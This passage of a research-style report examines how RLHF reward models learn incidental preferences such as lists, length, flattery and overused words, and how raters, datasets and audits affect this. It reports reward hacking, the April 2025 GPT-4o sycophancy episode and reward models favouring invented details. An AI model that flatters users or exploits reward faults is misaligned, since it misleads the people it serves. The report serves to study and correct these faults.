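Keeping the policy close to familiar answers doesn't solve this problem either. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) proposes a method that discourages the policy from writing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. It acknowledges that an unfamiliar prompt may have no familiar answers to stay close to, and leaves this case to further research.

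Hou and colleagues found a related limit in reward models that score each step of a solution. They had step-by-step labels only for mathematics. These models were consistently better than models trained only on final results when tested on new mathematics problems, but on science questions and programming they were better only at some model sizes.

More prompts for the policy can't make up for narrow comparisons. When Hou and colleagues ran PPO with more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but performance on most reasoning tests rose quickly and then levelled off. They recommend collecting as many varied prompts as possible for the reward model and a moderate number of good ones for the policy. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies two main obstacles to using more prompts. The policy exploits faults in the reward,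 which is known as reward hacking, and its answers become less varied. To address these, the paper proposes making rewards more reliable and favouring prompts that are harder for the policy to learn from.

### Widening the tasks

HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of a deliberately broadened dataset. Its predecessor had 9,125 comparisons, all in English, and left out programming. The new dataset has 40,476, divided into general requests, science and engineering (STEM), programming, and languages other than English. The programming comparisons cover 14 programming languages, and the multilingual ones cover 13 natural languages. Seventeen language models wrote the answers, and more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged them. Raters needed a relevant degree for STEM, work experience for programming, and fluency in the language for the multilingual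 part.

The researchers trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different parts of the data, then tested the reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two sets of answer pairs in which one answer is better. RM-Bench's hard pairs are those in which the worse answer is longer or has more formatting, so they show how far a reward model relies on style.

| Training data | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
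|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 9,125 | 77.3% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| General, STEM and programming | 32,413 | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| STEM only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Programming only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% |

(The researchers left ties out of training, so the reward models learned from somewhat fewer comparisons.)

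The new data beat the old, but the broadest dataset didn't produce the best reward model. Training on all the new data gave almost the same results as training on the STEM comparisons, which make up an eighth of the total. It did worse on both tests than training on the English data or the multilingual data.

Wang and colleagues connect this to answer length. When both answers were concise, the English and multilingual reward models each preferred the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was verbose, that rate fell to 59.8% for the English model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual model. Combining data with different stylistic leanings doesn't necessarily cancel the stronger leaning, particularly when the English comparisons outnumber the others four to one.

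The weaker preference for longer answers in the multilingual data does not establish that using other languages reduces this bias. A different company supplied the multilingual raters, who gave milder judgments. The prompts also came from an older collection than the general and STEM prompts, and the answers were shorter. Any of these differences could explain the result, and the subsets also differed in size.

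The programming comparisons show how a specialised criterion can fail to transfer. Wang and colleagues asked raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. The resulting reward model was the best of all on RM-Bench's easy pairs, at 94.0%, but barely better than chance on the hard ones. It did worse on RM-Bench's programming questions than the model trained on STEM alone, because those questions depend only on whether the code works. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a larger share of programming prompts in DPO lowered scores on programming tests, and that a nearly uniform random mix of prompts was hard to beat.

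The form of the reward model may explain some of the performance lost by training on broader data. Wang and colleagues also trained generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. On JudgeBench, the one trained on all the data scored 75.1%, compared with 73.4% for the English version and 72.3% for the multilingual one. On RM-Bench, the multilingual version was still ahead. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports that when generative reward models are trained on several domains at once, the domains interfere with each other, and developing some abilities hinders others. Its method first trains a specialist for each domain, then trains a single model to match the specialists' judgements.

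Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against their reward models using REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each sampled answer's reward with the average of the others. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the policy's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. The reward model that was more easily swayed by length therefore produced the higher-scoring policy. However, each policy trained on its own reward model's prompts, so the multilingual policy had trained on requests unlike those in this mostly English test. The judge was also a language model and may have favoured longer answers. A gain this large probably includes some real improvement, but we can't tell how much from this test.

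### Widening the languages

The closest thing to a test of prompt breadth at a fixed dataset size varies the number of languages. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) trained Aya 23 8B, an open model that handles 23 languages, on 50,000 prompts in English alone, in five languages or in all 23. They used RLOO and the same reward model each time. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, with ties allowed.

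| Languages of the 50,000 prompts | Wins, all 23 languages | Losses, all 23 languages | Wins, languages absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 46.4% | 38.9% | 46.3% |
| Five | 54.4% | 35.8% | 54.9% |
| All 23 | 54.0% | 38.0% | none absent |

Training in five languages instead of one raised win rates considerably, including in the 18 languages left out of training. Expanding from five languages to 23 brought no further gain on this test, although it raised the win rate on a summarisation task from 65.1% to 70.7%. Even the English answers won more often after training in five languages, though the data had only 10,000 English prompts instead of 50,000. The English figures are rough because the test had only 200 instructions. The averages across languages are also less precise than they look, because each language used translations of the same 200 instructions.

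The reward model stayed the same, so this experiment tested the variety of the policy's prompts, not of the comparisons used to train the reward model. It probably worked because the reward model already covered the languages. The model's rankings agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's 87.3% of the time on average and 87.9% in English. When Dang and colleagues used 230,000 prompts in all 23 languages, performance fell markedly after half a pass through the data. They suspect overoptimisation, because the larger run gave the policy more prompts and languages on which it could exploit the reward model's weak points.

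DPO gave a less encouraging result. As the 50,000 prompts were spread over more languages, the win rate across all languages rose from 43.3% to 47.0%, but the win rate in English fell from 52.0% to 44.5%. The DPO data also contained an accidental pattern, which came from how the researchers got two answers in each language. They paired an answer written directly in that language with one translated from English, and the translation lost 91% of the time. They intended this to steer the model away from clumsy translations, but a policy could reduce its loss on most of those pairs just by avoiding signs of translation.

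Reward models transfer partly between languages. *Relic* (2025) cites earlier findings that reward models trained on English comparisons often work in other languages, but reports that those trained on widely used languages are often unreliable for Indian languages with little training text. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that training language models as judges in English, Spanish or Basque helped in the other two languages, though training in the language of the test worked better. In *mR3*, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 72 languages, and the models did well even in some languages that were absent from training. The researchers say it is still unclear what makes multilingual training effective.

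Transfer between languages also varies when no learned preferences are involved. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), much of the improvement from reinforcement learning in one language carried over to others, but Swahili and Telugu gained less from training in other languages and more from their own. English often wasn't the best source, and for two of the models, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. The number of languages, like the number of prompts, is therefore a poor measure of coverage.

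### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would train reward models on the same number of comparisons, drawn from one, five or twenty domains, and run PPO against each model. Researchers would then count lists, flattery and other habits in the resulting policies' responses to prompts from every domain. A search found no such experiment from 2025 or 2026.

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) used China's catalogue of undergraduate programmes to generate Chinese prompts on 724 subjects, and built about 262,000 comparisons from them. They trained reward models on this dataset and on two smaller public ones, then used the reward models to train five language models with PPO, each from two starting points. On AlignBench, a test of Chinese answers scored here by GPT-4o, the policies trained with the broad dataset's reward model had the highest overall score in all ten cases.

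The broad dataset differed from the others in more than breadth. It was 15 to 24 times as large, and its answers were more than twice as long on average. GPT-4 had also labelled it, so a judge related to GPT-4 might have similar preferences. When DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, the broad dataset came first in only seven of the ten cases. Jin and colleagues say that the reasons for its success are still poorly understood.

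*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) controls dataset size more carefully, cutting its larger datasets to 10,000 examples each before comparing training on mathematics, programming and puzzles, separately and in combination. However, its rewards come from task-specific rules instead of a model trained on comparisons, so it can't show whether narrow comparisons would teach a reward model to favour the wrong feature.

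## What variety of raters and candidate answers the data need

A reward model can still learn the wrong value for a list from comparisons on thousands of varied prompts if the same few people judged them all. The estimate that 2,400 contrast pairs are enough assumes that the verdicts are independent, but a rater who loves lists will favour them in every pair. Hiring more raters averages out their individual quirks, but not a taste they all share. The candidate answers also need to vary, because raters can't express a preference between answers that are all alike.

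### How many raters it takes

Suppose raters' liking for lists, measured in points of reward, has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the population. If the population's average is zero, a rater one standard deviation above it has a mild preference, picking the list in 62% of otherwise equal pairs. When J randomly chosen raters each judge the same number of pairs, their average liking differs from the population's by about 0.5/√J. The last two columns show how an error of that size affects condolence letters at β = 0.1 if 5% of them contained lists before training.

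| Raters | Typical error (points) | Odds of a list multiplied by | Letters with lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 4.9 | 20% |
| 40 | 0.08 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 1.3 | 6% |

InstructGPT used about 40 contractors, which puts it in the middle row. To keep the multiplier for a typical error within 1.5, the limit used earlier for contrast pairs, developers need about 150 raters at β = 0.1 and about 15,000 at β = 0.01. These numbers depend heavily on how much tastes vary. If the standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 0.5, about 24 raters would be enough at β = 0.1.

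More comparisons from the same people barely help. If J raters share m contrast pairs equally, the squared standard error is about

0.25/J + 4/m

where the second term is the chance error in the verdicts themselves. Forty raters and 2,400 pairs give a standard error of 0.089 points. Ten times as many pairs from the same 40 raters reduce it only to 0.080. Ten times as many raters, judging six pairs each, reduce it to 0.048 with no extra comparisons at all.

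### Tastes that a whole pool shares

The formula assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter. If developers recruit from a pool that likes lists 0.2 points more than users do, hiring more people from that pool only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. At β = 0.1, the 0.2-point difference multiplies the odds of a list by 7.4, regardless of the number of raters.

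A fondness for words such as "delve" and "intricate", which language models are notorious for overusing, may be one such taste. To look for the source of this overuse, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. One version had only its initial training, and the other had also gone through instruction tuning and preference training. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first version's text and 51.4 times in the second's. The second version used 814 words significantly more than the first did, and all but one of them were also more frequent in its text than in the human-written abstracts.

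They then tested whether people prefer text containing these words. Llama wrote hundreds of abstracts from the same notes, and the researchers picked 30 pairs of similar length that differed most in their use of the suspect words. They left out "delve" and 20 other words that had already become notorious. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave up early, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters preferred the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

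A preference this weak would be too small to notice in any one rater's work. But it corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096 points, which would multiply the odds of the word-heavy version by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 15,000 at β = 0.01.

The evidence that raters prefer the word-heavy version is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test treats the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between raters and between pairs, but its very significant result comes from testing whether the word-heavy version's share of wins is above zero, not above 50%. The standard error in that analysis is about 1.6 percentage points, so the observed share of 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The word-heavy version also won just 46.6% of the pairs in which it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% of the other pairs. The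 researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and they suspect that the word was too noticeable.

It is also unclear whose taste this is. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an earlier paper with an inconclusive rater experiment, Juzek and Ward searched a collection of texts from different varieties of English and found no support for the popular theory that "delve" is common in Nigerian English. They now suggest that the raters' age, region or dialect might be responsible, or else the task itself, if people skimming unfamiliar text take certain words as a sign of quality. Recruiting raters in more countries could dilute a regional taste, but it may not help if the cause is skimming, which raters anywhere may do.

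The instructions can also give raters the same preferences. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged its answers to simple questions. Many more contractors following the same instructions might well have produced the same hedging.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

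Changing the weights of two rewards is enough to make flattery more likely, even if the scores each reward gives stay the same. Suppose the primary reward takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs reward adds 0.5. If the total reward is 90% primary and 10% thumbs, flattery lowers it by 0.22 points. At 60% and 40%, flattery raises it by 0.02. At β = 0.1, this 0.24-point shift makes the odds of flattery 11 times as high.

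The raters were ChatGPT's own users, so they were neither too few nor unrepresentative in the usual sense. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first post on the episode. When rating, the raters seem to have shared a preference for answers that agreed with them. Testing the update on a small group of users didn't reveal the fault, because those users liked it too. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the favourable figures.

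The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, but it doesn't test that conjecture. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe a version trained without the thumbs reward.

### A proposal about working conditions

Raters might also come to share a bias while they work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that strain from distressing material, heavy workloads and insecure contracts could lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers, and the paper has no direct evidence that strain has changed which answers anyone prefers.

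The arithmetic is useful even if the hypothesis turns out to be wrong. Raters who work for one vendor under the same conditions may make correlated errors, just as comparisons on one prompt do, and the same formula applies. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 and the correlation within a cluster is 0.1, they count as

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1)

or about 48 independent raters. With tastes that vary by 0.5 points, the error of their average would be 0.07 instead of 0.016. Nobody has measured this correlation among raters who compare answers, so the 0.1 is only illustrative.

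Averaging does not remove a bias that pushes raters in the same direction, even if the raters are otherwise independent. If 20% of judgements come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, the overall rate rises by 3 points. If judgements would otherwise be evenly split, the resulting reward gap is 0.12, and optimising the policy at β = 0.1 triples the odds of such an answer.

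Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the effect will be strongest on prompts about distress, loneliness or loss and close to absent on neutral questions, whereas a general training preference for warmth would raise it on all prompts. Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing content, but only companies that hold the raters' work records can test this.

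### What held-out raters can show

Ouyang and colleagues made the best-known attempt to check whether a model had merely learned its raters' tastes. Besides the experiment with five groups of contractors, they hired separate raters who had produced no training data. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. They hadn't taken the screening test that the contractors passed, so the result can't depend on that selection.

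Like the five-group experiment, this test could miss a taste that everyone involved shared, and both sets of raters came from the same vendors. The original contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The held-out raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the contractors did, but people can agree either because one answer is clearly better or because they share the same taste.

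Comparing the finished model with GPT-3 was also too easy a test to reveal a small bias. The contractors chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 about 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Even if every InstructGPT answer had a list, no GPT-3 answer did, and a liking for lists added 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing InstructGPT, raters without that liking would still have chosen it 82% of the time. Finding the bias would have required raters from a different pool and pairs of answers that were nearly equal in quality.

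Ouyang and colleagues described their model as aligned with a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves, and called for more work on broader groups. They had kept the team of contractors small so that they could communicate closely with people doing the work full-time. To save money, they usually had only one contractor label each comparison.

### Three pools of raters

Later datasets drew on a wider range of raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Community Alignment dataset and is the source of the comparison below. Anthropic's public comparison data dates from 2022 and PRISM from 2024.

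| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | none | 473 (two countries) | 2,215 (five countries) |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
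| Records each rater's choices separately | no | yes | yes |

(One comparison can be a choice among as many as four answers, so these totals differ from counts of pairs.)

The number of raters can overstate the effective size of a pool when some do far more work than others. Most of Anthropic's labels came from 28 of its 115 raters. If "most" means 80%, the pool is equivalent to about 43 equally active raters, not many more than InstructGPT's team. If everyone contributed equally to PRISM and Community Alignment, the typical error from individual raters' quirks would be about 0.01 points, which is negligible at β = 0.1.

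Neither pool is clearly better on the remaining problem, raters' shared tastes. PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), but nearly all of their comparisons are in English. Community Alignment includes four languages besides English, but it covers only five countries, and all its raters came through a data-labelling platform.

### Answers too similar to choose between

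Zhang, Milli and colleagues use an example to explain why the candidate answers need to vary as well as the raters. Two users each tell a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One might want an answer that draws on their faith, and the other might want a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, both users have to pick a secular answer, and the data won't show that their preferences differ.

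To find out how often this happens, they surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totalling 15,000 people. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and showed each person 20 of them in a local language. Each prompt came with four answers. Two took opposite sides on some dimension of values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

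The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. The researchers scored each person's choices from 0 to 1 on each dimension and averaged the scores. Most people were near the middle, but every country had a substantial share of people in each corner of the two-dimensional space. On these everyday prompts, values varied much more within countries than between them. Adding countries to a pool may therefore add less variety than adding different kinds of people from the same country.

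They then gave the same prompts to 21 leading language models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the two scales. GPT-4o had been right on 80–91% of the answers the researchers had written. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. The bias was smaller in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

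The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. This measure favours the models, because it counts everyone beyond that boundary as matched. But the main analysis excludes every case where someone chose the default Llama answer. If those people liked its secular style, the true share is higher.

Preference data can show a preference for an alternative only if the candidate answers include it. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30%. Raising the sampling temperature didn't reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

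To widen the range of answers, the researchers asked one model to write all four together and told it that they should "represent diverse values", without naming any. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one type of answer makes another of the same type less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%. If ordinary answers are drawn independently, a developer would need at least 23 per prompt to reach 60% coverage of traditional values.

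### Why PRISM's answers weren't varied enough

PRISM seems well placed to avoid this problem, because 21 different language models wrote its answers and many of its conversations concern values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this by building three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. The first used PRISM's original answers, the second used answers sampled independently from one Llama model, and the third used sets of answers that the same Llama model wrote to differ from one another. For each of the four values, GPT-4o chose the answers that best expressed it. The researchers then tried to teach that value to two Llama models by four methods: examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO.

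Models fine-tuned on either of the ordinary datasets expressed the target value better than the originals only about as often as chance, compared with roughly 70–90% of the time for models fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers. One model told to vary its answers was therefore a much better source of training data than 21 models sampled independently. The varied answers also helped with secular and self-expressive values, which the models already favoured, because learning to move in either direction requires answers that differ.

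In this experiment, GPT-4o's choices replaced all those of PRISM's 1,500 raters, and GPT-4o also judged the finished models. This design isolates the effect of the answers, because even a perfectly consistent rater couldn't teach the models its preference through PRISM's answers. The experiment didn't test how well the methods would learn from real people, who are less consistent.

Asking for answers that express diverse values won't necessarily vary their other features. If the traditional answers also tend to be longer or have fewer lists, the reward model will have trouble learning which feature raters preferred, as with the troubleshooting comparisons. In Community Alignment, the first set of answers in each conversation included three deliberately varied answers and one default answer, and raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. Those explanations may help where the choices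 alone are ambiguous.

### One score for people who disagree

With varied raters and varied answers, the data will contain more real disagreement, and an ordinary reward model has only one score per answer to represent it. Suppose 60% of raters choose lists in four out of five otherwise equal pairs, and the other 40% reject them just as often. Lists then win

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

of comparisons, and the reward gap is 0.24. The data would look the same if every rater had a mild 56% preference for lists. If half of the reference policy's answers contain lists, the best policy at β = 0.1 uses them in 92% of answers, although two in five raters strongly dislike them. This is preference collapse again, except that here the minority is a stable group of people who lose every time.

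Taking a majority vote before training makes the bias worse. If five randomly chosen raters judge each pair, the list wins the vote 61% of the time, and the reward gap nearly doubles to 0.45.

Such disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Not counting ties and slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000. The researchers classified samples of these disagreements by hand, allowing each to have several causes, though they agreed only moderately with one another on the categories. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, format in 20% and 32%, and factual errors and similar faults in only 14% and 24%. People therefore really differ over lists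 and length, even though these are the usual examples of incidental features.

Ordinary reward models' scores barely reflected strong disagreement among raters. One model, trained on HelpSteer2 to predict helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on the better one and 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed. When most raters called the pair a tie, the gap was 0.86. A policy trained on such scores is therefore rewarded nearly as strongly for giving the higher-scored answer when raters are divided as when they agree.

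Language models used as judges have the same fault. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). Judging this way can penalise a model for handling disagreement sensibly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked at the most divisive prompts in one public benchmark and found six ambiguous requests where a model had asked the user what they meant. The judge marked that answer as the loser in five of the six.

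### When a larger pool made things worse

Adding raters can even lower performance if the reward model can't represent their differences. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated robots. It trained reward models on the choices that 10, 25, 50 or 100 people made between pairs of short movement sequences, keeping the total number of comparisons the same. It then trained a policy on each reward model and measured how well the robot moved.

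The policy trained with a single transformer reward model got sharply worse as the number of raters grew. Two simpler methods declined less. A transformer version with a mixture of four "experts", separate parts of the network that each score a sequence in their own way, did about equally well with any number of raters. The single model and the mixture performed almost equally with 10 raters, but with 100 the single model averaged 77.4 on the six walking and running tasks and the mixture averaged 84.3. The mixture's extra capacity alone doesn't explain its advantage, since that capacity made hardly any difference with 10 raters.

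This is compatible with the calculation that more raters reduce the error, because that calculation concerns how closely a pool's average taste matches the population's. Yuan and colleagues scored the robots by a fixed measure of task performance, which doesn't depend on raters' tastes. A small group with consistent habits may be a better guide to making a robot run fast, even if it represents people in general less well. Condolence letters have no such fixed measure.

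The mixture also can't fit both people's judgements when two raters disagree about the same movement sequence. It weights its experts using only the sequence, with no information about the rater, so it still gives each sequence one score. It can, however, learn that people use different criteria for different movements.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

One way to represent such people is to record who made each choice and give every rater their own adjustment to a common score. The difficulty is that most raters supply little data. Statisticians deal with this by shrinking each person's estimate towards the group's average, and shrinking it more when there is less evidence. If tastes vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, an estimate from n contrast pairs keeps a share

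0.25 / (0.25 + 4/n)

of its distance from the average. A rater with PRISM's median of 19 comparisons would keep 54% of that distance, and one with Community Alignment's median of 67 would keep 81%. Those figures are optimistic, because few ordinary comparisons isolate a single feature.

*PEBS* (2026) uses this kind of shrinkage to correct for differences in how raters use a rating scale. It points out that a pooled reward model fits an average rater who may not match any real person, and that the model can be inaccurate for individuals even when its overall accuracy is high. Individual adjustments help least with new users, who have made no comparisons and so get the average.

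Modelling groups requires less data from each person. Some methods then optimise for the worst-off group instead of the average. In the example with 60% for lists and 40% against, if both groups' scores are centred on zero, this approach puts lists in half of the answers regardless of group size. Each user then gets their preferred format half the time, which is fairer than putting lists in 92% of answers but worse for everyone than asking users which format they prefer. The method also has to compare scores between groups, and because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, developers must choose one. *Hidden Consensus* warns that methods designed for diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

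Other methods predict how much people will disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models to output a mean and a variance for each answer. These models chose the preferred answer as accurately as ordinary ones, about 66% of the time on MultiPref. The researchers also measured how often a model ranked a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair that raters agreed on, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Their ordinary reward models did so 44–49% of the time, and the new ones 58–62%. A related model that predicted the whole spread of scores from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. This is an improvement, but the models would still misclassify many pairs.

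A simpler method is to train on the exact share of raters who chose each answer, instead of the majority's choice. But *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that this only shrinks the difference between the two answers' scores, and a small difference can mean either that raters have no preference or that they have strong, opposing ones. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) goes further by training language models used as judges to predict the full distribution of human verdicts.

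*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) changes DPO so that the strength of preferences varies across comparisons, following a distribution learned from the data without group labels. On PRISM, the better of its two versions raised a small model's win rate against its fine-tuned starting point from 51.1% with ordinary DPO to 62.3%. On Anthropic's data, the same version lowered the win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%, while the other version raised it slightly. Average results also concealed poor results for education groups with few raters. Because the strength is always positive, the method can represent some people liking lists more than others do, but not some people liking lists while others don't.

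Predicting the variance in reward doesn't by itself change how the policy is trained, because the usual training objective depends only on the average reward. Developers have to decide what the policy should do when the variance is high. For example, it could ask a question, offer both versions or follow the user's known preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) lists average, subgroup, personalised and robust objectives as options, and collecting more data won't show which is right. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when the text particularly affects that group, and training models that can adopt different groups' preferences.

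All of these methods work better when several people judge the same answers, but few datasets provide that. Even with ten raters, as on Community Alignment's shared prompts, an even split has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, so a model has to combine evidence from many prompts to distinguish a population that disagrees from one that has no preference.

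## How to detect and correct a learned pattern

Even carefully collected comparisons can teach a reward model an incidental pattern, so developers need to examine the finished model, ideally before they train a policy against it. To audit it, they list features it might favour, measure how many points each is worth on contrast pairs, and compare those values with people's judgements. They also count how often each feature appears in the policy's answers during training, and repeat the counts on prompts outside the training domains.

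### Listing the features

The comparisons are a good place to start. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds features in them without being given a list of features to look for. For each pair of answers, it turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild each difference from about four of 32 possible features. A language model reads pairs that strongly activate a feature and describes how the answers differ. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

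In votes from Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In Community Alignment, stressing sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, an effect few developers would have thought to check for. The tool can also show how the answers differ before anyone pays for labels. The answers in PRISM differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content.

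When used to predict raters' choices, the features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so the tool missed about a third of the usable information. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the method doesn't cover those.

A reward model can also favour features that rarely appear in the comparisons it was trained on. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used the model's scores to look for such features. They sampled answers to prompts on 20 topics, showed a language model the answers with their rewards, and asked it which features the high-scoring answers shared. Over several rounds, they tested its suggestions, kept the most promising and had a language model propose variations on them.

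The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases on seven of the topics, and ten replicated on new prompts. One was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers to questions about the assistant's political opinions. The search found it by accident, because one sampled answer contained a typo. Skywork scored answers 0.40 points lower for typos and 0.76 lower for repeated words, but 0.91 higher for extra spaces.

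Wang and colleagues also planted known biases to check that their search could find them. The researchers had already thought of these biases, so the test can't show how many unexpected ones the search misses. The reward model could still be biased on the other 13 topics, where the search found nothing.

Standard tests can contain the same patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search of the labels in RewardBench 2, with no patterns specified in advance. The search found that length and formatting were the main signs of a losing answer in one part of the test. A reward model can therefore choose the winning answer in some of those pairs by relying on length and formatting.

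### Comparing the reward gap with people's judgements

For each feature on a list, developers can rewrite answers to make contrast pairs, meant to differ only in that feature, and average the difference in score. Rewriting can also change other things, so Wang and colleagues used three language models from different companies to write the final test pairs. If a preference appears with all three, a quirk of one rewriter is unlikely to explain it.

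The average also depends on which prompts are used. On 512 varied prompts, Skywork scored responses with bold text higher but showed no clear difference for lists. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it scored lists much higher. If how-to guides make up 5% of an audit's prompts, and lists add one point to the score on those prompts and nothing on the rest, the average effect is only 0.05 points. Results broken down by type of prompt are therefore more useful.

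A reward gap is a fault only if it differs from the gap that people's preferences imply. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of people choose the answer with the feature, the gap should be ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose adding a list to a condolence letter raises its reward by 0.69 points, but people choose the letter with the list half the time. The correct gap is then zero, so all 0.69 points are excess. For recipes, a gap of 1.39 is correct if people choose the version with a list 80% of the time.

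Wang and colleagues used a simpler rule, counting a feature as a bias if the reward model scored it higher on average but a judge chose it less than half the time. This rule misses preferences that the reward model exaggerates. If people choose a feature 55% of the time, it should add 0.20 points to the reward, but the rule would not flag a reward model that adds 2 points.

They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead of people. Any biases in a language model used as a judge would carry over to the audit, and *BiasScope* (2026) describes a method for finding them. The three commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic answers much more often than people did, so an audit using them as judges could have approved a reward model that favoured flattery.

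The danger of a learned pattern depends on how often the model already produces it, as well as on the size of the reward gap. In one round of the search, triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41 points, which at β = 0.1 multiplies their odds by 60. If one answer in a million has them, they would still appear in only 0.006% of answers. Invented details about made-up events raised the reward by 2.52 points, although the judge chose them only 16% of the time. Language models invent details much more often than they triple-space their text, so the preference for invented details is far more dangerous.

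### Forecasting and tracking the policy

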